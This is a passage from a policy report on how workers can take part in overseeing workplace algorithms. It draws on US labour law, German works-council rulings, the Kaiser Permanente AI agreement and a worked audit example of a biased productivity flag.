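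Senator Robert Wagner, the Act's sponsor, argued that workers need representatives who are "not subservient to the employer with whom they deal". He thought employers did the most harm by sponsoring a committee and drafting its rules while it was being formed, and that company-run unions stood in the way of real bargaining. His concern applies to AI too, because a hospital could pick a friendly committee, get it to approve the flags and tell everyone else that the staff had agreed.

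In *Electromation*, several employers' groups argued that American companies needed such committees to compete in world markets, and the company pointed out that it had not known of any union activity when it formed them. The Board replied that it could not override Congress's clear intention. Low union membership has since strengthened one argument for loosening the ban. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, puts private-sector union membership at around 6%. Most other private-sector workers have no lawful way to sit on an advisory committee of the usual kind.

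In 1996 Congress passed the TEAM Act, which would have relaxed the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it. The Board now has a new Republican majority and is preparing to reconsider precedents from the Biden years, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported in August 2026. *Electromation* is much older and rests on the wording of the National Labor Relations Act, so substantially changing the ban would probably require Congress to act.

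A narrow exception seems better than repeal. Congress could permit committees in companies without a union if staff elected the members by secret ballot, management could not write the rules or remove members, and the law protected members from dismissal. This would meet most of Wagner's objection about subservience. Employers could still use a committee to discourage staff from forming a union, so the exception should end wherever a union wins recognition. Employers already have some room under the present law. The Act lets them pay employees for time spent conferring with management, and Wagner thought they should perhaps not be penalised for merely suggesting that employees organise a committee.

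### Couriers, contractors and sites without a manager

Some workers, including some of the people whom algorithms manage most closely, have neither a union nor a council that could send anyone to a forum. Couriers for food delivery companies in Braunschweig, Kiel and Bremen tried to solve this by electing their own works councils, according to heise online's *Federal Labor Court*. On 28 January 2026 the Federal Labour Court decided three cases about such councils at one company.

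The company had offices in "hub cities" and only couriers in "remote cities". It communicated with the remote couriers mostly through an app, but people still made the important decisions. In Bundesarbeitsgericht case 7 ABR 26/24, coordinators in one hub approved leave, revised shifts and decided on warnings and dismissals for couriers in three cities. Couriers in one remote city, which the court calls K, had elected their own council.

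The court held that K was not a unit that could have a works council. Under German law, an establishment needs a management structure that directs its staff. Even a dependent part of an establishment needs some institutional management of its own with the authority to give instructions. The judges reasoned that a works council exercises its rights against that management, so without it a council would have nobody to deal with.

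The councils argued that a shared interest among the couriers should be enough. The court replied that workers in one place may not agree on everything, and that the boundaries would shift whenever their views changed. It accepted that representatives should be close to both the workforce and decision-makers, and that these aims often conflict. It said the same test applied to digital work unless parliament changed the law.

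Eurofound's *Germany* (2026), a summary by an EU agency, explains that under the rulings, couriers in a remote city count as part of the nearest hub or the central operation. They can vote in works council elections there, but they cannot have a separate council. In the case about K, the court sent the challenge to the election back to a lower court because it was unclear whether the employee who filed it had the company's authority in time.

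The court's reasoning makes some sense for an oversight forum, which also needs a manager it can question. But a council in a distant hub may know little about the streets, weather and waiting times in K, and the couriers there may be too few to win a seat. The law lets a union and an employer partly remedy this by drawing the boundaries differently in a collective agreement. The hub's council could also invite a courier from each remote city to its meetings about the app.

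Neither remedy would help workers the company doesn't employ. In a statement in The Left Berlin's *More bad news for Lieferando works councils* (2026), the couriers' general works council says Lieferando wanted to move 2,000 jobs to subcontractors and bogus self-employed workers. The same app might then direct the same deliveries, but Lieferando would no longer employ the couriers.

*Worker Power and Voice in the AI Response* (2024), from the Center for Labor and a Just Economy at Harvard Law School, proposes a form of worker representation for the United States that does not depend on a union. Workers would elect an AI impact monitor wherever an employer uses AI to collect private information about them, track their performance or make decisions such as dismissals. The monitor could be a colleague or an outsider, perhaps someone with computer science expertise. Employers would pay for the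 monitor's training time and could recover the cost through a tax credit. A worker dismissed by an algorithm could ask the monitor to demand an explanation from a human manager before the decision became final. Monitors would also report anonymised complaints to regulators, who would publish them.

A single monitor could not do everything a forum does, but could give scattered workers a first point of contact. Couriers who never meet would struggle to choose a candidate, so the centre also wants employers to open their communication systems to workers and provide private online meeting spaces. The centre would extend new protections to contractors who employ nobody, invest little beyond their own equipment and depend economically on a single company. Competition law can treat self-employed people who act together as a cartel, so these contractors would need an exemption.

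### Representation across a whole sector

A sectoral body covers many employers at once, which suits people who work for several of them or whose own employer has little control over the software. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, defines sectoral bargaining as bargaining between one or more unions and multiple employers, with a binding agreement that applies across an industry or sector. A standards board, by contrast, is a public body on which representatives of workers, employers and government recommend or set minimum conditions.

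In the United States, federal labour law prevents states from introducing sectoral bargaining for most private employees, a restriction known as preemption. States can still create standards boards (Center for Labor and a Just Economy, 2025). In November 2026 Patrick Oakford proposed going further in *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a brief from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He wants Congress to lift preemption for bargaining with multiple employers over AI and related technologies. Limiting the change to AI may make it easier to pass, but could leave out conventional rota software.

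Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026) has also drafted a model state law on sectoral bargaining. It describes bargaining with single employers as poorly suited to automation, AI and "fissured workplaces", where companies divide the work among contractors. According to its guide to the draft (Center for Labor and a Just Economy, 2026), states could pass a version that took full effect only if federal labour law no longer applied. California and New York took a related approach, with laws that would replace the federal system if the Board stopped functioning. Federal courts have largely blocked both laws for now.

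Alex MacDonald, a lawyer at the employers' firm Littler Mendelson, wants courts to be stricter with state labour laws. In *Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards* (2026), he argues that courts should strike down a state law if it bypasses an important part of the federal process, was meant to do so, and contradicts Congress's vision. Otherwise, he warns, there will be only "labor laws" instead of one labour law. A company that operates in forty states has an interest in uniform rules, but the argument carries less weight for workers whom the federal Act excludes, such as farmworkers, domestic workers and independent contractors.

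Supporters also disagree about how much a board can achieve. The legal scholar Brishen Rogers, whom Roosevelt Forward quotes, values wage boards because they guarantee workers representation, whereas ordinary labour law only gives them ways to obtain it. The labour law blog OnLabor warns that the boards are "no substitute for unions".

In the invented hospital group's case, a board could forbid every hospital to discipline someone because of a flag alone. The group's competitors would face the same costs, and agency workers would have the same protection wherever a staffing firm sent them. But the board would not know that this group's threshold counts half days as full days, and it would be unlikely to summon the group's head of workforce planning. The 2024 Harvard proposal therefore combines the two levels. Sectoral commissions of workers and employers would negotiate minimum standards,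 and the elected monitors would help enforce them in each workplace.

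## Bringing in frontline expertise

People can represent a group of workers without knowing how that group does its work. A union officer who left portering ten years ago may know what porters want from a rota but not how they log jobs on the handheld devices they carry now. Equally, a clerk who understands every fault in a piece of software may have no mandate to accept it for anyone else. Management can exploit confusion between expertise and representation by asking a keen user whether a tool is good and treating the answer as the workforce's consent. Representatives who don't know the work can also waste their influence fighting a feature that staff never use.

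In the invented hospital group, the elected members can argue on principle that a productivity flag should never lead to a warning, but to show the flags are wrong, they need to know how staff record their work. Suppose the system counts the jobs each porter closes on a handheld device. A porter who waits with a frightened patient closes fewer jobs, and so does one who works in the building with the unreliable lift. Every porter there knows about the lift, but the supplier doesn't, and neither does the head of workforce planning, who set the threshold.

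### What frontline staff notice

In summer 2024 Kaiser Permanente began testing software that rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses on its telephone advice lines. According to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), one nurse complained that the AI would "grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition for patient privacy, more transparency and the right to use their own judgement. The tests ended that November, although union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. The timing suggests the petition helped, but Kaiser would not discuss the tool, so outsiders can't be sure.

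The nurses knew that calls through an interpreter often take half an hour or more, so a manager who judges nurses by average call length will penalise those who take many such calls. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that management routinely criticised them for calls of more than 15 minutes. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess nurses. Debru Carthan, a Kaiser radiologist who sits on a union group's AI committee, worried that the tone software could discriminate against nurses from different cultures. A forum could check this by comparing scores, but only if someone raised the concern.

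The same nurses could not say whether shorter calls harmed patients, because they lose contact with patients when the call ends. CalMatters, the news organisation that includes The Markup, requested records from a state regulator in 2024 and found no patient complaints about Kaiser's call times. Frontline staff can also miss faults, as happened with the laboratory system in Owens and colleagues' interviews.

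More than 2,000 nurses responded to a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, an American union. Half said their employer used algorithms to analyse health records, and two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. The survey cannot show who was right, and nurses with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. But if nurses had somewhere to report disagreements, a hospital could check what happened to the patient in each case.

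Frontline staff also influence whether a tool gets used. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, summarise a 2022 article about decision-support tools at Duke Health, an American hospital system. The article described how frontline staff can stall a tool by resisting it when it brings them little benefit, adds to their work or reduces their autonomy. It recommended asking staff early on what they struggle with and working with suppliers to adjust the tools. A forum that hears nobody on a ward uses an alert should therefore find out why before recommending more training.

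Staff cannot report on a system they don't know about. The California Nurses Association's contract requires Kaiser to announce new technology, but the union says Kaiser sometimes gives no notice. It asks members to tell the union when they encounter a new tool. The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which includes Carthan's union, runs a similar campaign called "see something, say something". These reports can reveal tools that management never announced, but they will miss software that staff don't see, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

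### The talks at Kaiser Permanente

Kochan and colleagues watched Kaiser and some of its unions design a forum from the beginning. Kaiser has more than 240,000 employees and insures and cares for 12.9 million people. It has had a formal partnership with unions since 1997. In 2005 the partners created unit-based teams, in which frontline workers and managers from one department, often with a doctor or dentist, meet regularly to improve how they work. Kaiser now has more than 3,500 of these teams. In 2018 the unions split into the Coalition and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The Alliance represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees and negotiated the AI agreement.

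The Alliance and Kaiser gave the subject to a group of 17 union and 17 management representatives. Between May and August 2025, the group met six times for two or three days each and talked for more than 150 hours. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone argues about terms. The facilitators gave the example of two people quarrelling over an orange, who may find a solution once they say what they want it for.

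At least two of the researchers took notes at each session they observed. They also attended the union side's private meetings but not management's, so they had to infer some of management's concerns. Kochan, one of the researchers, had suggested forming such a group and had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides. Both sides could comment on a draft of the report. The report is therefore most reliable on what people said in the observed sessions, and its praise for the result should be treated with more caution.

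Few of the managers present were closely involved in clinical operations or decided what technology Kaiser buys or builds, and some union members wondered who made those decisions. The managers were very interested, and sometimes surprised, when union members described tools that had added paperwork or ignored how staff worked. This is modest evidence that frontline knowledge had not been reaching them, even though Kaiser had 3,500 teams for collecting it.

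### What "inception" means

Both sides wanted workers to be involved early, but they disagreed about what "early" meant. The unions took involvement "at inception" to mean helping to define the problem and compare possible solutions. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when planning for implementation began. They pointed out that some information was confidential, that Kaiser's regions and units bought technology separately, and that busy union representatives might struggle to assess unfamiliar products in time. One manager warned that the word "inception" would lead to grievances (formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract), because ideas and pilots start in many places and nobody could say whether workers had joined early enough.

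By the time implementation planning starts, someone has already decided what the problem is and usually which product will solve it. If the porters in the hypothetical hospital group had joined at that stage, they could have discussed how a flag should look on a ward manager's screen, but it would have been too late to suggest repairing the lift instead. A contract could avoid much of the argument about when to involve staff by naming an event that leaves a record, such as the first budget request or the first approach to a supplier.

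The Kaiser agreement does not define inception. It provides for employee input during the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution, and it makes the new task force a forum for "early engagement". Each side can interpret this wording as supporting its own position, so the task force will have to decide what inception means when it handles its first project.

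The two sides also disagreed about whose expertise counts. Managers who had bought technology before thought specialists should have the main say in choosing products and negotiating with suppliers. Frontline members replied that they knew whether a tool would fit the work, and several had seen managers ask for their views after making the important decisions. These views concern different questions, since a specialist can tell whether a product will connect securely to the patient records and a nurse can tell whether anyone will have a hand free to use it.

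The unions and managers found it harder to agree on the word "override". The unions wanted to protect workers who depart from an AI recommendation. Managers said licensed clinicians are already legally required to decide for themselves. But the unions also represent many people without a licence, whose experience may give them equally good reasons to disagree with the software. Under the final text, AI shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice", and the negotiators added the last two words to cover non-clinical staff. The text also mentions the ability to intervene "as appropriate". A receptionist who ignored a recommendation would have some support from this wording but no clear protection.

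Union members repeatedly asked for a full list of the AI tools in use, and managers replied that it might not be feasible. The researchers attribute this partly to Kaiser's decentralised buying and partly to the small number of IT professionals in the talks. Kaiser also declined to give The Markup a list. A company that buys this way may well find a complete inventory difficult, but it could start with the tools it knows about and add those that staff report.

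### What the agreement created

One of the agreement's two main parts is a national task force with five labour and five management members. It discusses "national" initiatives, meaning those that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and can agree to take on other large projects. It shares information about planned systems, helps solve problems when systems are introduced, identifies training needs and evaluates whether the agreement works. Either side can raise concerns, including about the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation or discipline. The agreement describes the task force as a "working body", not a think tank, but it can only make recommendations. Local unions keep their right to notice and bargaining.

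The core seats are meant for senior leaders from labour and operations and for executives with technology experience. This is sensible if the task force is to influence investment, and Kochan and colleagues want it to include the executives who approve the spending. As a result, though, most members will not use the tools themselves. Others can attend by invitation, but the agreement reserves no seat for a current frontline user.

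The unit-based teams are supposed to fill that gap. Under the second part of the agreement, they receive training in innovation and look for problems that technology might solve. Kaiser is to improve the database where they record their projects, so that it also holds ideas without a sponsor and lets people see trends across regions. Labour will have a say in changes to the database, according to OFNHP's *National Bargaining Update*, one Alliance union's report to its members.

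It is unclear who will read the teams' ideas. If every team submitted one a year, the task force would receive almost 300 a month. Somebody has to sort them, combine those that describe the same fault and tell the teams what was done about them. The negotiators considered giving this job to the regional councils that coordinate the partnership, but thought the councils were too overloaded and too different from one another. In the end they told the councils to assign some of the work by 1 April 2026, and left the task force to decide which body would link it with the teams. Kochan and colleagues cite research on AI and on older suggestion schemes in which such middle layers were critical to keeping workers interested.

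The teams' part of the agreement also favours good news. It mentions innovation opportunities, success stories and ways to spread ideas, but no procedure for a team that thinks Kaiser should withdraw a tool. Such a team could presumably tell its union, which could raise the matter at the task force. A simple remedy would be to accept faults and objections in the database as well as ideas, and to keep failed projects visible. Kochan and colleagues suggest that the database should include attempts that stalled.

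The negotiators rejected three other arrangements for the top level:

- Management at first thought the existing procedures were enough. The group acknowledged that these did not reliably bring out workers' concerns early.
- Labour proposed joining the committees that already made technology decisions. Management objected that they handled confidential and financial matters and needed specialist knowledge. Both sides also recognised that seats there would not by themselves get workers involved early enough.
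- Some members wanted to give AI to a joint task force on affordability that had worked well. Others feared that its full agenda would crowd AI out. The researchers had a further worry, which they did not hear anyone raise, that a body devoted to saving money might favour tools that replace staff.

The option of having workers join the existing committees deserved more consideration. A separate task force can discuss technology at length while others make the actual decision. Confidentiality agreements could have addressed part of management's objection, and a worker on the buying committee would at least know when a project had started.

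### Strikes and a late start

Negotiators approved the whole AI agreement on 22 August 2025, but it could not take effect until union members ratified their new contracts, and pay talks went badly. The old contract expired on 30 September, and the Alliance unions went on strike for five days in October. On 26 January 2026, about 31,000 members of UNAC/UHCP, the largest of these unions, began another strike. Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026) reported on the strike that day, and it lasted four weeks.

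That month Kaiser also moved to end national bargaining and settle the remaining issues with each local union. It said the national talks had made no real progress on pay since September. UNAC/UHCP's *Bargaining Updates* (2026) called the move illegal and an attempt to divide the Alliance. The unions eventually accepted the 21.5% pay rise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October, and the parties attached the AI agreement to each local contract.

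The agreement required the task force to be set up within 120 days of ratification. UNAC/UHCP announced on 20 March that its members had ratified their contracts, and *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026) told Kaiser's staff on 16 April that all 52 contracts had passed. The deadline therefore fell between mid-July and mid-August 2026, depending on which date counts. By early December there seemed to be no public record of the task force having met. MIT Sloan's September article *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes the task force as though it had already set strategy, but it summarises the July report, which treats the launch as still to come. The article also says that Kaiser is upgrading the project database.

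The future of the teams is also under discussion. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a draft memorandum from March, puts the unit-based teams and some joint task forces into an addendum that runs initially until 31 December 2026. Talks on how to "reconstitute" the partnership are due to end the same day unless the parties extend them. If there is no new agreement, the addendum lasts as long as the partnership agreement, so the teams would not necessarily end in January. The memorandum does not name the AI task force.

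The AI talks took less than four months, but a dispute over something else then delayed the result by about seven months. Employers and unions that agree on a forum could avoid such a delay by giving the forum its own start date, so it can begin work while they are still arguing about wages.

### Bargaining, and committees elsewhere

In June 2026 Kaiser offered an AI committee to the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), whose members include Kaiser therapists in Northern California. NUHW (2026) called the committee "toothless", telling members that it would meet for an hour a quarter, include a few "token" union members and advise on tools Kaiser had already chosen, and that Kaiser could ignore the advice. The union said it would welcome a truly collaborative committee, but would not discuss the details until Kaiser guaranteed, as it had in Southern California, that AI would not replace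 clinicians.

The Alliance also accepted a task force that can only advise. But its members already had an agreement protecting them from layoffs when technology changes, which probably made it easier to talk about improving AI tools. A therapist who explains exactly how to conduct a first assessment may be helping to design their own replacement. An employer that wants candid answers from its staff should first tell them what will happen to their jobs.

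UNITE HERE, a union of hotel, casino and catering workers, relies on bargaining instead. Since 2018 it has won contracts that require employers to negotiate whenever they intend to introduce new technology while the contract is in force. The union calls this midcycle bargaining and has used it more than a hundred times in seven years, according to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*. It also works with academic researchers to find out how workers experience existing tools, and with developers to build better ones. The number of negotiations doesn't show how often a hotel changed its plans, and an employer that "intends to implement" a technology has usually chosen it already.

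There is support for giving frontline staff seats on hospital AI committees, but little data on the practice. *Implementing health AI?* (2025), from the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, recommends including nurses and other clinical staff. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help to shape AI investments and the design of tools. Chang and colleagues found that most American hospitals have a committee or task force that evaluates predictive AI, but no survey seems to have established how many of these include nurses or porters, or whether those members can vote. Hospital regulators or researchers could find out by adding two questions to an existing survey.

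### Where to put the people who know

The most obvious design is to reserve seats on the forum for frontline users, who hear the whole discussion and can correct mistakes immediately. But one or two people cannot know every system. A nurse who understands the rota may never have seen the software that ranks job applicants. In the invented hospital group, the people who work directly with the rota software are ward managers, so a voting seat for "a user" would also give management an extra vote and upset the balance between the two sides. User seats should therefore either carry no vote or count towards the user's own side.

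Rotating users brings in more people and prevents any of them from becoming a committee specialist who no longer does the job. If they all change at once, though, the forum has to explain the system again each time. The hospital group could appoint users for a year and replace half of them every six months, so half always have some experience. Elected representatives should keep their longer terms, since they need time to learn how to question a director.

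A separate panel for each important system matches people to software better. Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, divides AI oversight into tools for patients, clinicians, the workforce and researchers, and refers high-risk decisions to executives, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy* describes. This division makes clear which workers to invite, though it doesn't itself give them a seat. The hospital group's panel for the rota could have six members: a ward manager, a day nurse, a night nurse, a porter, a cleaner and an agency worker. They would examine faults and report to the forum, where the elected members would decide what to demand. The forum should set up panels only for systems that affect many people or can seriously harm a few.

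Peer advisers are colleagues with extra training who help others to use a system. Kaiser used them when it introduced electronic medical records. Kochan and colleagues propose peer advisers for AI, citing Adam Litwin's 2011 study of employee involvement and health information technology as evidence that other workers valued and trusted those at Kaiser. Because advisers help people every day, they hear about small faults that nobody would take to a committee. They may also be the first to learn of "shadow use", in which staff use outside AI tools without permission, sometimes with patients' data. Colleagues will stop confiding in advisers who pass names to management, so advisers should report the problem without naming the person, unless a patient is in danger.

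For the hospital group, a rota panel and peer advisers look like the best combination, with the elected members keeping all five workforce votes. Suppose several advisers hear from part-time nurses that the flags treat half days as full days. They enter this in a shared log, and the panel looks for similar reports from other wards. It then asks for the number of flags per hour worked, separately for part-time and full-time staff. If the difference is large, an elected member presents the figures to the head of workforce planning at the next meeting, and a panel member attends to explain how the shifts work. The advisers then pass the answer on to the nurses. Kaiser's negotiators left open how reports would get from the wards to the national meeting.

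### Delay, enthusiasts and extra work

Kaiser's managers raised speed more often than any other interest in the talks. They feared that slow decisions would frustrate staff and leave the company behind its competitors. Union members answered that early involvement saves time because workers spot design flaws before the company has paid for them. Both sides acknowledged that moving too fast could mean costly rework. Kochan and colleagues agree with the unions, but they offer examples and arguments and do not compare how long projects took with and without worker involvement. Involving workers probably saves time on tools that change how people work and wastes it on routine ones. The hospital group could give its rota panel ten working days to comment on a proposal. If the panel missed the deadline, the project could continue, and the panel could still raise faults later.

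Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. People who enjoy new software will be quicker to join an AI panel than those who avoid it, and people with a grievance may be quicker still. At a conference before the Kaiser talks, some workers feared for their jobs, some already used AI at work, and others wanted to know how they could influence it. A panel drawn only from the second group would have given management a misleadingly positive picture. The hospital group can fill some places by lot from the staff rota and make sure the panel includes someone who has stopped using the system or never wanted it. Bias matters less when a panel reports possible faults, which the forum can check against the records, than when it reports that everyone is happy.

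Frontline involvement can become unpaid work. Kochan and colleagues warn that the AI agreement gives the unit-based teams another responsibility, and that the teams will need time for it. Advice-line nurses at Kaiser say they often get 30 seconds or less between calls when the lines are busy, which is hardly enough to finish their notes, let alone describe a software fault. In the hospital group, six panel members who each spent three hours a month would need 216 hours a year. Twenty peer advisers with one hour a week over 48 weeks would need 960. With the 480 hours for the elected members, the total is 1,656 hours, slightly less than one full-time job in a workforce of 4,000. The group should schedule and cover these hours too. Otherwise only people with spare time will take part, and the night staff and agency workers who know most about the system's faults will be the first to drop out.

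## Technical competence and independent experts

When ward staff report that the system seems to flag part-time staff too often, someone on the forum has to work out whether the figures support this. Members can do this without writing software, but they need to be able to interpret an error rate, ask what data the supplier used to train the scoring model, compare results across groups of staff and tell whether an update has changed the system.

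Spain's labour ministry has published a guide that works well as a list of questions for forum members to ask. Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Worker participation and representation*, a report for the EU's workplace safety agency. Under the guide, employers should disclose the variables a system uses and the weight given to each, the training data, how the developer validated the model, its error rates, and any changes that affect how it works. They don't have to hand over source code, but people without technical knowledge must be able to understand the information. An employer can still give a clear answer that leaves out something important, and forum members have to notice the omission.

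### How a low error rate can hide a bad flag

Suppose the system in the invented hospital group flags every shift in which an employee completes too few jobs. It uses the same threshold for half days as for full days, though the threshold is low enough that most people on half days still pass. The group's internal auditors take a random sample of 1,000 shifts and check them by hand. They find the system was wrong about 50 of them, so the head of workforce planning can truthfully tell the forum that the system is 95% accurate.

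| | Full days | Half days | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts checked | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Really below standard | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Missed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Error rate | 1.5% | 19% | 5% |

The system wrongly flagged 38 of the 190 satisfactory half-day shifts (20%) and 8 of the 760 satisfactory full-day shifts (about 1%). Half days make up a fifth of the shifts but 83% of the wrong flags. About four in five of the flags that ward managers receive for half days are wrong.

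Even for all shifts together, half of the 92 flags are wrong. The overall error rate is low mainly because the system correctly left 904 satisfactory shifts unflagged. A system that never flagged anybody would also be 95% accurate, because its only mistakes would be missing the 50 real cases. Members should therefore ask what share of the flags are wrong and what share of satisfactory shifts the system flags, with separate figures for each group of staff.

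They should also ask how many shifts the auditors checked in each group. If the sample had included only 19 satisfactory half-day shifts, the auditors would have had about an 8% chance of finding no more than one wrong flag, and the problem might have looked trivial.

The auditors also had to decide which shifts were really below standard. If they judged a porter unproductive for spending an hour with a frightened patient, the table would record the system's flag on that shift as correct. People who know the work should help set the standard before the audit starts.

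At ten minutes a shift, checking all 1,000 shifts would take about 167 hours. Checking only the 92 flagged shifts would take about 15 hours. This would show that half the flags are wrong, but not how many real cases the system missed. A forum mainly worried about unfair warnings could start with the flagged shifts.

### Training data and updates

Suppose the supplier then replaces the fixed threshold with a score trained to predict which employees will receive a disciplinary warning. Some past warnings resulted from the old flags, so the model could learn to associate half days with warnings. Members can discover this without seeing any code by asking whose records the supplier used, from which years, and what the model was trained to predict. If the records came from hospitals where hardly anyone works half days, the scores of people who do will be based on little relevant data.

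To find out what an update has changed, the evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same shifts. Comparing June's flags with July's would not separate the effect of the update from changes in staff and patient numbers. If each version flags 92 of the 1,000 shifts but only 70 of those shifts are the same, the update has changed the result for 44 shifts without changing the total number of flags.

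In the presentation *KI im Betrieb*, Gerst (2026), an official of the German metalworkers' union IG Metall, lists frequent updates and the introduction of many AI systems at once among the difficulties that works councils face. No forum can examine every update in depth, so the hospital group's forum could ask the evaluator to run this comparison for each one and bring members only those that change more than, say, 1% of results.

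### How prepared German works councils are

The best figures on the competence of such bodies come from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on telephone interviews with managers at German companies that had works councils, 385 in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The survey also included interviews with works council members, mostly chairs, 224 in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

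| Works councils that... | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| had enough information from management to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| had enough training opportunities | 42% | 57% |
| had taken no step to build AI expertise | 70% | 51% |
| had used their 2021 right to an outside expert on AI | 16% | 17% |
| disagreed with management about what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

Works councils learned more about AI that year, although those who said they had enough information were still a minority. In 2025, 30% had used external training courses, 26% external consulting, 26% in-house training and 18% union events. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that public debate made managers more willing to share information, and that the EU's AI Act encouraged training because it requires companies to teach basic AI knowledge to employees who work with AI. Works councils also had more reason to learn,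 since the share of companies regularly using AI rose from 50% to 62%.

Works council members had hardly any more time to deal with AI than before, and rated their own expertise about the same. They also found it harder to get outside advice on introducing AI. The researchers are not certain why, but suspect that councils now need specialised advice about particular systems and find general consulting inadequate.

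Works councils did not become more involved as their knowledge grew. In 2025, 53% took part in introducing new technology, 44% in monitoring its use and 35% in planning it, with no statistically significant change since 2024. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two worlds of co-determination, in which about half the councils work cooperatively with management while the others have to fight repeatedly even for rights that the law guarantees. Typical disputes concern how long a pilot may last, whether the council can bring in outside experts, and what happens to performance data. Gerst presents similar results from IG Metall's own survey of 2,600 workplaces in autumn 2025, in which 45% of works councils had no part in projects to change how their companies work.

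Where the two sides negotiate, they increasingly put AI rules in writing. The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31. Among the 160 companies surveyed in both years, it rose from 2 to 12, so changes in the sample cannot explain the whole increase.

Managers and works council members mostly agreed about AI's effects, at least on average. A majority expected no effect on jobs, and 76% of managers and 62% of works council members saw productivity gains. Works council members were somewhat more likely to expect more intense work, less freedom to make decisions and closer scrutiny of individual performance. Both groups reported that staff had become more accepting of AI.

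The survey covers companies with at least 50 employees in manufacturing, energy and selected services, and deliberately includes many larger ones. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* therefore warns that the survey does not represent the whole economy. The survey includes no hospitals and no companies without a works council. Members also judged for themselves whether they had enough information, and people who know little about a system may not realise what they are missing.

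The reported share of companies using AI also depends on whom researchers ask, and how. Works councils in IG Metall's survey reported AI in 27% of workplaces, less than half the Weizenbaum figure. The Weizenbaum researchers asked managers about specific applications in eight areas of the business, and the two surveys covered different industries. Works councils may also be unaware of some systems, or not regard them as AI.

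### Germany's right to an expert

Section 80(3) of Germany's Works Constitution Act lets a works council call in experts it needs for its duties "after making a more detailed agreement with the employer", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation. The need can be hard to prove. Loschelder (2026), a law firm, describes a case in which a regional labour court refused a works council an expert on a pay scheme because its members knew the jobs well enough to assess them themselves.

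Since 2021 the Act has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, and the employer pays for the expert. If the pay scheme in that case had relied on AI, the council would presumably not have had to prove that it lacked the knowledge to assess the scheme.

The works council still has to agree the details with the employer, including who the expert will be and what the work will cost. A guide from TBS NRW, an advice centre for works councils, covers employers' objections that information should not leave the company or that they will not work with a particular person. The first objection is weak because the law binds experts to the same secrecy as works council members. The second may be reasonable if, for example, the expert also works for a competitor. To avoid repeating the argument each time, the two sides can agree on a permanent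 AI expert, which the Act expressly allows.

A works council can also question the employer's own specialists. When the council needs knowledgeable staff, the employer must provide them and take the council's suggestions into account, unless urgent operational reasons prevent this. The Act forbids the employer to disadvantage these staff for helping. At the hospital group, the person who connected the rota system to the staff records could probably explain in an afternoon which records the system reads, but may be less willing to criticise the director who bought it.

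Employers objected to the AI rule from the start. In 2021 BVAU, an association of company labour lawyers, argued that an unconditional right to experts on "so-called" AI products would make already costly negotiations more expensive. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, calls for the rule to change. But only about one works council in six has used it, so fears that councils would bring in large numbers of experts look exaggerated so far. The Weizenbaum survey doesn't show what those experts cost, or how many councils gave up after an employer objected.

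### Arguments over what counts as AI

It is easier to get an expert when a system counts as AI, so the label has financial consequences. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think this may be one reason for the growing number of disputes about definitions, along with the variety of the technology. vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from a Bavarian employers' association, adopts the definition in the EU's AI Act. Under that definition, AI is roughly a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

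Gerst considers this definition broad but points out that an explanatory passage in the Act creates uncertainty. According to that passage, the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

The hospital group's patient forecast would probably count as AI because it learns from past data. But the original productivity flag only compares a job count with a threshold set by the head of workforce planning. Management could argue that the flag is not AI, and a German works council might then have to prove that it needed an expert to assess the flag, which is the part of the system most likely to get someone disciplined. If the supplier replaced the threshold with a trained score, the flag would become AI, though a porter might notice no difference.

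A forum's founding agreement can avoid this by providing an expert whenever software affects shifts, pay, monitoring or discipline, regardless of how the software works. A court in Nanterre, France, used similar reasoning in January 2026. A company had a program in which staff recorded their skills, and was replacing it with two similar ones. According to *Déploiement de l’IA*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, the court accepted that the old program already used AI and that the new ones did not do substantially more. It still treated them as new technology because the whole workforce would have access to them and managers would use the data in annual appraisals. However, the case was about consultation, and CMS notes that French courts are more divided about the right to an expert.

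### The French right, and the Copilot case

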